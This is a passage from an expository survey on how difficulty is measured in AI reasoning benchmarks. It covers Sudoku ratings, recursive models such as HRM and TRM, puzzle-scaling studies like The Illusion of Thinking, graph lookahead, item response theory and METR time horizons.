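The public set's ratings come from another solver, which guesses when its own rules run out. The model solved nearly all the puzzles with low ratings but only about half of those rated between 3 and 3.5. Yet Shah and colleagues had removed from the test every puzzle on which their own solver had to guess, so accuracy fell on puzzles that need no backtracking, at least for a solver with the seven rules. The highly rated puzzles probably require more of the complicated rules, or longer combinations of them.

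It is not entirely clear what the ratings measure. Shah and colleagues define them in one place as the largest number of guesses active at once and in another as the average number of guesses. The OpenML dataset description (2022) describes them as the average depth of the search tree over ten attempts.

Most puzzles in the public set have low ratings. According to npm's *Sudoku Puzzle Generator* page, which describes scripts for generating such a database, most puzzles are rated between 0 and 2, and a few are rated 7 or more. OpenML gives a maximum of 8.5 and states that "43 of the puzzles" have a rating of zero, which almost certainly should read 43%. Removing the puzzles that need a guess probably made the remaining set even easier.

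An overall score of 94.2% fits such a mix if groups in which the model solves only half the puzzles make up at most about 12% of the test set. The score also depended on the test set. Without beam search, the same model scored 87.2% on its own test set and 94.8% on an older set of 18,000 puzzles.

Shah and colleagues also gave 3,000 puzzles to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with four solved examples in the prompt. Neither model solved any, but both are now long out of date.

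### Sudoku-Extreme

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, argued that the usual Sudoku sets are too easy to test reasoning. The most popular one, the Kaggle set in the solver comparison above (not the set Shah and colleagues used), can be solved entirely with elementary rules. They compiled Sudoku-Extreme, which includes puzzles that enthusiasts had collected for being exceptionally hard for people, and rated each puzzle by how often t-dillon's fast solver, tdoku, had to backtrack. Sudoku-Extreme averages 22 backtracks per puzzle, compared with 0.45 for Sudoku-Bench, a recent set of handmade puzzles.

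About 27% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme are easy, since Wang and colleagues list about 1.15 million easy puzzles and 3.10 million challenging ones as its sources. They set aside a tenth of the puzzles for testing, or 422,786 according to *Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement* (2025). If the test set has the same proportions and the easy puzzles need almost no backtracking, the challenging ones average about 30 backtracks. Ratings vary widely, from 0 to 465 in what appears to be an earlier release of the data on Hugging Face.

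The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a network with 27 million parameters that reads the whole grid and outputs all 81 digits at once. Before it answers, it updates an internal state over many rounds, using one module that changes quickly and one that changes slowly. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 puzzles, plus variants made by renaming digits and rearranging the grid. It solved 55.0% of the test puzzles, but if it solved all the easy ones, it solved only about 38% of the others.

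A standard transformer of the same size, which does not repeat its computation, scored 0% after the same training. With all 3.8 million training puzzles it reached 16.9%, less than the share of easy puzzles in the set, while HRM came close to 100%.

Three language models from early 2025, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1, all scored 0.0%. This is surprising if about a quarter of their puzzles were easy. They may have failed even the easy ones, perhaps because of output limits or formatting, or their sample may have contained only hard puzzles. HRM also had the advantage of training on the same kind of puzzle.

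Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) got better results from a simpler design, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), in *Less is More*. Its single two-layer network updates its internal state six times, revises its answer, and repeats. With 5 million parameters and 1,000 training puzzles, TRM scored 87.4% on Sudoku-Extreme. Much of the improvement came from training the network on a full cycle of updates. Training it only on the last step, as Wang and colleagues had done with HRM, lowered the score to 56.5%.

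The 87.4% score also depends on a design that suits a small grid of fixed size. This version of TRM has no attention, the mechanism that lets language models relate distant parts of a text. With attention, TRM scored lower on Sudoku-Extreme, at 74.7%, but it scored 85.3% on finding the shortest path through 30×30 mazes, compared with 0% without attention.

HRM's two-speed hierarchy seems to matter less than its repeated computation. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) tested two designs of similar size that repeat their computation without a hierarchy. The better one solved 51.4% of 500 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, close to HRM's 55.0%. Such scores depend heavily on when training stops. The other design reached 48.4%, then fell to 9.6% two epochs later.

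All these comparisons use the language-model scores from early 2025. Jolicoeur-Martineau copied them from Wang and colleagues instead of testing newer models, and later work on HRM repeats them. They don't show what general-purpose models can do at the end of 2026. A model that can run code can also avoid the difficulty by using a solver such as SK_BFORCE2, which solves even the 376 hardest forum puzzles in about 140 microseconds each.

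### Whether the recursive models reason or guess

Wang and colleagues thought HRM's intermediate grids resembled a search with backtracking. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, disagree. HRM's error falls smoothly from round to round when averaged over many puzzles, but on a single puzzle it typically drops a little at first, stays level for many rounds, and then either suddenly drops to zero or never reaches it. In some failures, the internal state settles on a wrong grid and stops changing.

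To see why the model gets stuck, Ren and Liu counted the repeated digits in a grid ŷ:

$$E(\hat{y}) = \sum_{u}\sum_{d=1}^{9} \max(0,\; n_{d,u} - 1)$$

Here u runs over the 27 rows, columns and boxes, and n is the number of times digit d appears in u. A correct solution has E = 0. In one example Ren and Liu examined, the model had settled on a grid with few repeats, and the path from there to the solution increased E before lowering it. The grid resembles the near-solutions that Cheeseman and colleagues blamed for the difficulty of hard random problems. Ren and Liu caution that the model may not be minimizing E.

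They conclude that HRM guesses, meaning that it jumps to a plausible complete grid and tends to stay there, whether or not the grid is correct. These guesses are not random digits, which would practically never work because even with only two options in each of 50 empty cells, there are more than 10¹⁵ ways to fill the grid.

The sudden drop in error is weak evidence for this, because a backtracking solver would show it too. The solver makes no visible progress while it explores a wrong guess, then finishes quickly after the right one. HRM can also settle on a wrong grid and stay there indefinitely, which is better evidence because a backtracking solver eventually rules out every wrong guess.

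Renaming the digits provides further evidence. Swapping every 3 with every 7 leaves the puzzle logically the same, so a method that applied the rules reliably would solve both versions. Ren and Liu ran HRM on renamed copies of each puzzle and took a majority vote among the runs in which the model signaled that it had finished. They also tried voting across ten versions of the model saved during training. The last column of the table is for a model whose training included easier puzzles.

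| Method | Original training | Easier puzzles added |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Ten saved versions | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Renamed digits | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

Nine renamed copies raised the original model's score by 18 points, even though its training had included renamed puzzles. Whether HRM solves a puzzle therefore depends partly on arbitrary labels, as Llama 3.3's success did when Verma renumbered the variables of pigeonhole formulas.

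Ren and Liu add that careful reasoning should gain little from repeated attempts. This part of the argument is less convincing, since SAT solvers that make random choices also gain a great deal from restarts. A short program could have picked out the correct attempts without the vote, because any completed grid that keeps the clues and obeys the rules is the solution.

### Failures on nearly complete grids

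Ren and Liu also took completed grids and erased a single row or a single cell. A person can fill in one missing cell at a glance, and such a puzzle would be rated zero because it requires no guessing. HRM found and kept the correct answer on only about 75% of these puzzles. It often found the solution in the first rounds and then changed it to a wrong one. In rarer cases it never found the solution, even with one cell missing. Its design doesn't protect the given digits, so it can overwrite them too.

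HRM was still more accurate on these puzzles than on Sudoku-Extreme, where it scored 55.0%, so puzzles that are easier for a backtracking solver were also easier for HRM on average. But solving a puzzle that takes a solver dozens of backtracks did not guarantee that HRM could solve one that takes none. Extra clues mostly remove options for a backtracking solver, but they can make the input unfamiliar to a trained network.

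According to Ren and Liu, HRM fails because it trained only on extremely hard puzzles. The composition of Sudoku-Extreme suggests a slightly different explanation, which is that the model had probably never seen a grid with one or nine empty cells. If Wang and colleagues drew the 1,000 training puzzles at random, around 270 were easy, but easy puzzles still have many empty cells. Those in the Kaggle set have 46 on average. A typical Kaggle puzzle and a grid with one missing digit are both rated zero, yet they are very different inputs for the network.

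This also explains why training on hard problems worked better for Richardson and Sabharwal, whose easy formulas had the same format and about the same number of variables as the hard ones.

To fix the problem, Ren and Liu gave HRM a second copy of each training puzzle with a random share of the empty cells filled in. The model then stopped failing on nearly complete grids and no longer abandoned correct solutions. Its single-run accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose by about five points, although the added puzzles were all easier than the originals.

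## Problems made larger until models fail, and how often such problems occur in practice

Some puzzles, unlike Sudoku, can be made larger by adding pieces, and several studies have enlarged them step by step until models failed. These failures matter more if people often face problems that large, and one group has measured how common such problems are in real data.

### Four puzzles of adjustable size

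Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models from early 2025 on four puzzles:

- In Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks has to move from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with a third peg to help. A larger disk may never lie on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the only empty space or jump over one checker of the other colour.
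- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Checker Jumping with n checkers of each colour takes (n+1)² − 1. The other two puzzles take a number of moves roughly proportional to the number of pieces. A program checked every answer move by move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 answers per model at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens.

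"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models, which write at length before answering, with similar models that answer more directly. The pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. On small puzzles, the direct models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. The boundaries between small, medium and large come from the models' own scores, so they don't measure hardness independently.

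In part of the comparison, both kinds of model had the same total number of tokens, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right. This favours models with short answers, because they get more attempts. This advantage may explain some of their lead on small puzzles, but not the failure of both kinds on large ones.

The reasoning models generated more tokens as the puzzles grew, up to about the size where their accuracy collapsed. Beyond that size they generated fewer, although they were still well below their token limit.

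Including an algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. For Tower of Hanoi, the algorithm was the standard recursive solution, so the models only had to carry it out. But for Checker Jumping, it was a procedure that tries every legal move and backtracks from dead ends. A model following that procedure would still have had to search, so the Checker Jumping result is weak evidence about whether models can carry out a known solution.

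### Unsolvable puzzles and unfinished answers

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) points out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases in their original study and scored every answer to them as a failure. They later removed these cases, and note that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

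Lawsen also argued that Tower of Hanoi answers were too long to write out. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens, and 13 take about 82,000, which exceeds the token limit. But most models' accuracy had collapsed before nine disks, and the move list for eight takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen therefore suggested that models end their answers early even when they have tokens left, and cited an answer that stopped after remarking that the list was getting too long.

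Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move comes early, typically around move 40 or 50 of 255 with 8 disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with 10. A model that merely stopped writing would leave a correct but incomplete list. They also reran R1 with random sampling turned off. It then failed at 8 disks, where it had solved 18.2% with sampling on, so random slips were not the main cause.

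A later study, *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026), found that models sometimes attempted a puzzle and got it wrong, and sometimes abandoned it as too long. The study gave six models 270 Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks and used a panel of language models to distinguish the two kinds of failure.

| Model | Share of failures in which the model gave up |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
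| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and R1 gave up most often, and they are the reasoning models whose written reasoning was available to Shojaee and colleagues. Their study kept only answers that listed moves in the requested format. This probably removed many refusals, which would explain why they saw mainly wrong moves. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom gave up, and nearly all its failures were wrong attempts.

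Igbinedion and colleagues think models give up because they overestimate how many tokens they need. In answers that expressed worry about length, the overestimate averaged 24%. That seems too small to fully explain why models give up. It would raise the estimate for a 12-disk move list from about 41,000 to 51,000 tokens, which is still within the limits of the models they tested. Training a model on successful answers without such worries cut the behaviour by more than half, so at least some of it is a habit that training can change.

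*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model's success rate still dropped sharply at around eight disks, which suggests that long answers were not the only problem. Two copies of the model taking turns began to struggle at four disks, and often moved disks back and forth legally without reaching the goal.

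Lawsen instead asked for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Several models almost always wrote a correct one, though there were few trials. The program is a textbook example, so this result mainly shows that the models knew the method, and their failures on long move lists came from carrying it out.

### What size measures

Tower of Hanoi requires no search, however many disks there are. The solver moves the smallest disk on every other turn, always to the next peg in the same direction around the three pegs. On the turns in between, only one legal move leaves the smallest disk where it is. An extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and the chances to make a mistake, but the same simple rule still determines each move.

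In River Crossing, a larger puzzle can be easier than a smaller one. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved it with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It failed most often, and used the most tokens, with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, every actor can stay with their own agent. Two pairs row across and one pair returns to fetch the next, so 100 pairs need 197 crossings. A boat for three can't carry two pairs, so some pairs have to split up, and few ways of doing this are safe.

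The number of moves doesn't predict which puzzle a model will fail. Shojaee and colleagues found that models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with around 100 moves, yet failed River Crossing puzzles with around 10. The size of the search space doesn't explain this, because River Crossing with three pairs has at most 128 arrangements (each of the six people and the boat can be on either bank), while Tower of Hanoi with eight disks has 6,561. A program can search either space almost instantly. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few River Crossing solutions in training, which is plausible but untested.

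Even within one puzzle, models make far more errors on some moves than on others. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the best strategy and asked for one move per request, so they did not have to plan or keep track of a long answer. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. In Checker Jumping with 12 or more checkers per colour, its error rate was near zero on most moves but over 50% on a few. Different models had trouble with largely different moves, so these moves are not hard in themselves.

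The table shows how often o4-mini completed Checker Jumping. For the last column, Pushkin and Abbé also had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its answers for the next move differed, and they combined predictions made from neighbouring positions.

| Checkers per colour | Moves | One answer per move | Majority vote on each move | Vote with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
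| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Voting corrects occasional errors, but if the model usually gets a move wrong, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. With 13 checkers per colour, one such move stopped every run.

The number of pieces is therefore a reasonable measure of hardness within one puzzle, as long as adding pieces adds more steps of the same kind. We can't use it to compare the hardness of different puzzles, or to distinguish a model that makes occasional slips from one that always fails at the same few steps.

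### Sudden drops in accuracy

Small errors add up over the moves of a puzzle, as they do over the clauses of a formula. For Tower of Hanoi, Utsho and colleagues approximate the chance of success as

$$P(\text{success}) \approx p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

where p is the chance of getting one move right. If p is 99%, the model solves 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. Measured against the number of moves, the decline is smooth, with accuracy halving every 69 moves. It looks abrupt against the number of disks because each new disk doubles the moves.

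The greater number of moves in larger puzzles explains only part of the collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly every five-disk puzzle. If we take this to mean 98%, and its error rate per move had stayed the same, it would have solved about 85% of the eight-disk puzzles, but that is the size at which it began to fail. It also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10. Its individual moves must have become less reliable in larger puzzles.

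Utsho and colleagues define a model's collapse threshold as the size at which its accuracy falls fastest. Any falling curve has a steepest point, so finding one does not show that the decline is abrupt.

In *Logical Phase Transitions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from those behind SimpleLogic and the 75-variable SAT tests, report sudden drops in accuracy on logic problems written in English. They score each problem by its number of logical operators, such as "and", "not" and "every", weighted by type, plus the number of inference steps. As this score rises, accuracy stays fairly stable, falls steeply over one or two narrow ranges, and ends near one-third, the accuracy expected from guessing. They found this pattern in all the models they tested, including open models from the Qwen and Gemma families and two small versions of GPT-4.1.

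In research on random formulas, "phase transition" describes a property of the formulas, whereas a "logical phase transition" is a drop in a particular model's accuracy. The satisfiability threshold does not depend on the solver, and it gets sharper as formulas grow. The location of the accuracy drop varies from model to model, and Zhang and colleagues say that researchers have to measure it for each one. They have no equivalent of increasing formula size that would show the drop getting sharper. Formulas also become easier for solvers again past the satisfiability threshold, while the models' accuracy stays at chance after the drop.

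The evidence that the drops are abrupt is also limited. How steep a curve looks depends on the scale, and Zhang and colleagues took the square root of their score because this fitted the models' accuracy best. They report that one model, Qwen2.5-7B, had accuracies of 75.5%, 58.4% and 39.4% on problems of low, medium and high complexity, which a gradual decline could also produce. The score's correlation with accuracy is −0.39, against −0.37 for the number of inference steps alone, so counting the operators adds little.

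### A measure of how far a model must look ahead

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which the work grows only in proportion to the size of the problem, so that a long solution would not exhaust a model's token limit. The model gets a list of one-way links between numbered nodes and must find a path from a start node to a goal.

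Path length is a poor measure of hardness here, because if every node has only one outgoing link, the next step is obvious however far away the goal is. Rameshkumar and colleagues therefore use lookahead, the number of rounds of outward search needed to choose the correct first step. In one of their examples, the start node, node 5, links to nodes 3 and 4. Node 3 links to the goal, and node 4 leads only to a dead end. One round of search reaches nodes 3 and 4, and a second reaches the goal through node 3, so the lookahead is 2. They also count branches, the number of links leaving the start node, which is two in this example.

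They turn the same graphs into proof problems by replacing each node with an invented property and each link with a rule, such as "If someone is cetgu, they are imuack". The model only has to give the next step of the proof.

By this measure, an existing benchmark was much easier than its label suggested. NLGraph classes graphs as hard by their number of nodes, and its hard graphs have at least 26. But each possible link is present with a probability of at least 0.3, and in such dense graphs almost every node is close to every other. For N nodes and link probability p, the average path length is about

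$$\frac{\ln N - \gamma}{\ln(pN)} + \frac{1}{2}$$

where γ is about 0.577. With 26 nodes and p = 0.3 this gives 1.8, and the lookahead can't exceed the path length. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99% on these graphs and R1 scored 96%, while V3 scored 79% and GPT-4o 75%. These scores show how the models do when they have to look about two steps ahead.

Rameshkumar and colleagues built a generator, DeepRD, to cover a wider range. It lays out a path to the goal, adds false branches of about the same length, and then adds random nodes and links, undoing any that would reduce the lookahead. Finally, it shuffles the node numbers so that they provide no clues. The test set has 2,220 problems, with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches. It also includes unbranched chains up to 1,536 deep.

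When the models had to write out the full path, R1 and o3-mini did well up to a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, or less with many branches. V3 and GPT-4o failed earlier. OpenAI's larger o3, which the researchers tested only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, scored 10% with two branches and 0% with more.

On the proof problems, the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed earlier, at lookaheads of about 16 to 32. It then levelled off near one-half with two branches and one-quarter with four, the rates expected from guessing the next step. Raw scores would therefore make problems with few branches look partly solved. GPT-4o had the highest apparent accuracy at large lookaheads, probably because it usually just gave a short guess.

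Much of the models' trouble lies in finding the right link in a long, shuffled list. When the links of a chain were listed in the order of travel, all the models were nearly perfect. Judging by its written reasoning, R1 had overlooked a listed link in 15 of 20 cases where it wrongly reported that no path existed. The need to look ahead doesn't fully explain the collapse, because the models also failed on long chains, where there is never a choice to make. Token limits don't explain it, since R1 and o3-mini rarely reached them.

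Lookahead and text length also grow together in DeepRD. A graph with lookahead L and B branches has at least L × B nodes, so a lookahead of 100 means at least 200 nodes with 2 branches and 1,600 with 16. If the models could only handle lists up to a certain length, their accuracy would also fall at smaller lookaheads when graphs have more branches. To isolate the effect of lookahead, researchers would have to compare graphs with equally long lists but different lookaheads.

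### How common large lookaheads are in real data

Rameshkumar and colleagues then measured how often such problems occur in existing data. They used ConceptNet (a network of everyday concepts), the knowledge graph ogbl-wikikg2, and a large network of citations between papers. They also combined 24 other datasets, including program structures and biological interaction networks, into one distribution. In each graph, they treated every pair of connected nodes as a possible problem. When a graph had too many pairs to compute, they sampled starting nodes.

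For mathematics, they used NaturalProofs, a collection of written proofs. A proof has no fixed set of links to search, because a mathematician can always derive further statements that don't help the proof. They therefore used the number of lines in the proof as a substitute for lookahead.

| Data | Where the models' accuracy collapses | Real cases below that point | Real cases above it |
|---|---|---|---|
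| ogbl-wikikg2 | lookahead of about 100 | about 99% | about 1% |
| 24 other graph datasets, combined | lookahead of about 100 | about 99% | about 1% |
| NaturalProofs | 16 to 32 lines | 50% to 75% | 25% to 50% |

Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that most real cases are within the range where reasoning models succeed, with a long tail outside it. This fits the graphs well but fits the proofs less well, since a quarter to a half of the proofs are longer than the length at which the models' performance collapses.

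The 99% figure doesn't account for branches. A quarter of the nodes in these graphs have more than about seven outgoing links, and some have thousands. Accuracy falls earlier when there are more branches. On the other hand, the figure for proofs may be too pessimistic, because a line of a written proof is not the same as a round of search. Someone writing a 32-line proof may never have to plan more than a few lines ahead.

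Pairs of nodes are also a poor sample of the questions people ask. As an example of deep reasoning, Rameshkumar and colleagues ask how many asteroids were found between one of Jupiter's large companions and asteroid 4239 Goodman. They say that answering this from a knowledge graph takes 177 steps, but a person could get close by subtracting the two asteroids' catalogue numbers. The lookahead a real question requires depends on the method used to answer it, just as the number of conflicts a solver encounters depends on its method.

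Rameshkumar and colleagues tested models on the proofs themselves by changing one line of each, for example replacing "closed interval" with "open interval", and asking models to find the error. Accuracy dropped sharply as proofs got longer, which is consistent with the results on the synthetic problems but hard to interpret. Accuracy also dropped with length on unaltered proofs, where the right answer was that there was no error. A model with a small chance of wrongly objecting to each line would do worse on longer proofs even if it could follow every argument. Some of the source texts also contain flaws of their own.

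The shares in the table apply only to the models in the study, all from 2025 or earlier. A model that handles larger lookaheads fails on fewer real cases, but the distribution of lookaheads in real cases stays the same, so researchers can recalculate the shares for newer models.

Large lookaheads are rare in real data, so models also get little training on them. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) gives this as a reason for training on a modified version of DeepRD, which can produce any number of problems with a chosen lookahead.

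### When an easy benchmark is a fair one

If real problems are mostly easy, a benchmark of mostly easy problems may predict everyday performance quite well. Suppose 99% of a user's problems are easy, and a model solves 99% of those but none of the hard 1%. It will solve 98.0% of this user's problems. It would score 99% on a benchmark with no hard problems, an overstatement of only one point.

For this user, a deliberately hard benchmark would be far more misleading. If half of its problems were hard, the same model would score 49.5%. Benchmarks tend to get harder over time because developers move on from those that models have mastered. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, looked at 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used. At least one of the three companies had reached 80% on 27 of them. Fifteen of the other 25 had come out in 2025 and eight in 2024.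 Developers choose such tests because they still distinguish between models, which is a different goal from matching the problems people have.

This defence of easy benchmarks is sound when someone asks one question at a time and all mistakes are about equally serious. It does not apply to users whose few hard problems matter most, such as a company that handles routine cases itself and wants help with the rest. It also does not show how reliable a model is on the hard cases or in tasks with many steps.

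### How much a perfect score in one stratum proves

A benchmark that copies the real mix will contain few hard instances, so even a perfect record on them proves little. If a model fails on a share f of the instances in a stratum, it has a chance of (1 − f)ⁿ of solving n randomly chosen ones without a mistake. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the f for which this chance equals 5%:

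$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Instances solved without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

DeepRD has 10 problems for each combination of lookahead and branches. Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers per puzzle size, and ZebraLogic has 40 puzzles per grid size. A model that solved all 40 puzzles of one size could still fail on about 7% of all puzzles of that size.

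The bound is weaker still if it must hold in every stratum at once. ZebraLogic has 25 grid sizes, and a lucky streak in any one of them could make its bound too low, so each bound needs 99.8% confidence for all 25 to hold together with 95% confidence. At that level, 40 successes out of 40 are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 14.4%.

If 1% of real problems are hard, a benchmark of 1,000 problems with the real mix has about 10 hard ones. To include 299 hard ones, it would need about 29,900 problems. Testing 299 problems from each stratum, 598 in all, requires far fewer. Weighting the two accuracies by the real shares then gives an average for everyday use, alongside a separate figure for the hard cases. The weighting requires an estimate of the real shares, so measurements like those of Rameshkumar and colleagues are useful even if their samples are imperfect.

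### Rare hard steps in long tasks

Hard cases are much harder to avoid in a task with many steps. If 1% of steps are hard and they occur independently, a task with 100 steps contains at least one with a probability of

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Suppose each step of a task independently has a 1% chance of being hard. A 500-step task then has an over 99% chance of including at least one hard step. A model that never fails on easy steps and fails on half of the hard ones would score 99.5% on single steps but complete only about 61% of 100-step tasks.

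The share of tasks that contain a hard step depends on how those steps are distributed. It can be as low as 1% if the hard steps all fall in the same few tasks, and it is 100% if every task has exactly one. Checker Jumping is close to the second case for o4-mini because every puzzle of a given size contains the same error-prone moves. Predicting how a model will do on long tasks therefore requires knowing both how common hard steps are and how they cluster.

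A model can also recover from a failed step if something detects the failure, such as a program that rejects illegal moves. If each attempt at a hard step independently has a 50% chance of success, the model succeeds within five attempts 97% of the time. Retrying does not help when the model makes the same mistake every time.

For the same reason, perfect scores on single steps are weak evidence about long tasks. After 40 successes in a row, the failure rate per step could still be 7.2%, and at that rate a model would complete fewer than one in a thousand 100-step tasks. Showing that it completes at least 90% of them would take 2,844 single steps in a row without a failure, and would require assuming that steps fail independently and that nothing corrects a mistake. Testing whole tasks requires neither assumption, and 29 in a row without a failure are enough. Researchers test whole tasks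 when they measure time horizons, which are how long a task can be before a model usually fails.

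## Difficulty measured by people and by models

Solver effort can measure the difficulty of a Sudoku or a formula, but most benchmarks consist of items that no solver can rate, such as history questions or requests to fix a bug. Researchers grade the difficulty of these items mainly by which models fail on them or by how long skilled people take to complete them.

### Difficulty from right and wrong answers

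Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who answered different questions. It gives each item a difficulty b and each model an ability θ on the same scale. The probability that the model gets the item right is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

A model has a 50% chance of getting an item right when its ability, θ, equals the item's difficulty, b. The item's discrimination, a, determines how quickly that chance rises with ability. If a = 1, a model with θ = 1 gets an item with b = 0 right 73% of the time and an item with b = 2 right 27% of the time. If a = 2, the figures are 88% and 12%.

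Because θ and b can't be observed directly, a program estimates them by finding the values that best fit a table of right and wrong answers. The simplest version, the Rasch model, uses the same a for every item. Suppose a = 1, and 80 models solve only the first of two items while 20 solve only the second. The expected ratio between these groups is e^(b₂−b₁) whatever the models' abilities, because θ cancels out. The second item is therefore harder by about ln 4, or 1.39. Plain accuracy does depend on the models' abilities, so an item that only weak models have tried will look harder than it is.

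The method can't rank items that every model fails, because the best-fitting difficulty for each of them is infinite and any finite value comes from the statistician's assumptions. The method also gives each item one difficulty for all models, which can't fit results like Verma's, where Llama 4 did better on expander formulas and the other two models did better on ladders.

An item can also look hard because its answer key is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The official answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible, so a perfect physicist would score about 84%. If a model solved 90% of the 83 sound questions and never matched a faulty answer, about two-thirds of its apparent failures would come from the answer key. That share would be larger for a stronger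 model.

Item response theory would rate these faulty questions as the hardest in the set. Stronger models do no better on them than weaker ones, so a discrimination near zero can expose them. The Rasch model can't show this because it uses the same discrimination for every item. The review covered only text questions that need several steps of physical reasoning, so the error rate may differ in the rest of the exam. Nwadike and colleagues note that correcting the labels of other benchmarks has changed scores and even rankings.

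### Training at one difficulty and testing at another

Researchers have used difficulty ratings to test whether training on easy problems prepares a model for hard ones, and the early results conflicted. Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that training on easy data prepared models for hard questions almost as well as training on hard data did. Yang and colleagues found that year that hard data made models more consistent on easy problems than easy data did. Ding and colleagues got the best results when training and test difficulty matched. In 2025, Pikus and colleagues reported that training on only the hardest examples worked better than training on all the examples.

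Kordi, Nayak and colleagues suspected in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) that human judgments of difficulty caused some of this disagreement. The training methods also differed, and a common difficulty scale would not change that. Pikus and colleagues used reinforcement learning, while Ding and colleagues trained models on worked answers.

Kordi and colleagues collected published results for more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets. They estimated each question's difficulty with the Rasch model and divided every dataset into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest. They then trained seven open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the others.

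Training on questions of one difficulty helped most on questions of similar difficulty, and helped less as the gap widened. When the gap was large, a model sometimes did worse than it had before the extra training. Training on only easy or only hard questions did not consistently improve performance across the whole range of difficulty.

This evidence concerns small additions to models that had already learned from a great deal of mixed material. A tenth of the largest dataset is about 1,200 questions, and a tenth of the smallest is about 76. Richardson and Sabharwal got a more encouraging result with satisfiability problems, where training near the threshold helped on both easy and hard tests. But their problems all came from one generator, whereas general-knowledge questions missed by similar numbers of models may have nothing else in common.

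The model-based ratings agreed poorly with the usual human measures. The table shows some of the rank correlations, where 1 means both measures put the questions in the same order.

| Dataset | Human measure | Correlation with model-based difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Length of the answer | 0.56 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Number of reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| MATH | Number of reasoning steps | −0.08 |
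| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | Length of the answer | −0.13 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | Length of the answer | −0.28 |

The number of reasoning steps is a fair guide to difficulty in one mathematics dataset but useless in the other. So if researchers sort a benchmark by a measure like this and find no drop in accuracy, they can't conclude that the model handles hard questions well.

### How METR measures time horizons

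Working time is a more direct measure of human effort than the length of an answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses working time to rate tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

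METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For times of one hour and four hours, that is two hours.
2. It runs the model six times on each task and scores the results automatically.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success P to the human time t.
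4. It finds the time at which this curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

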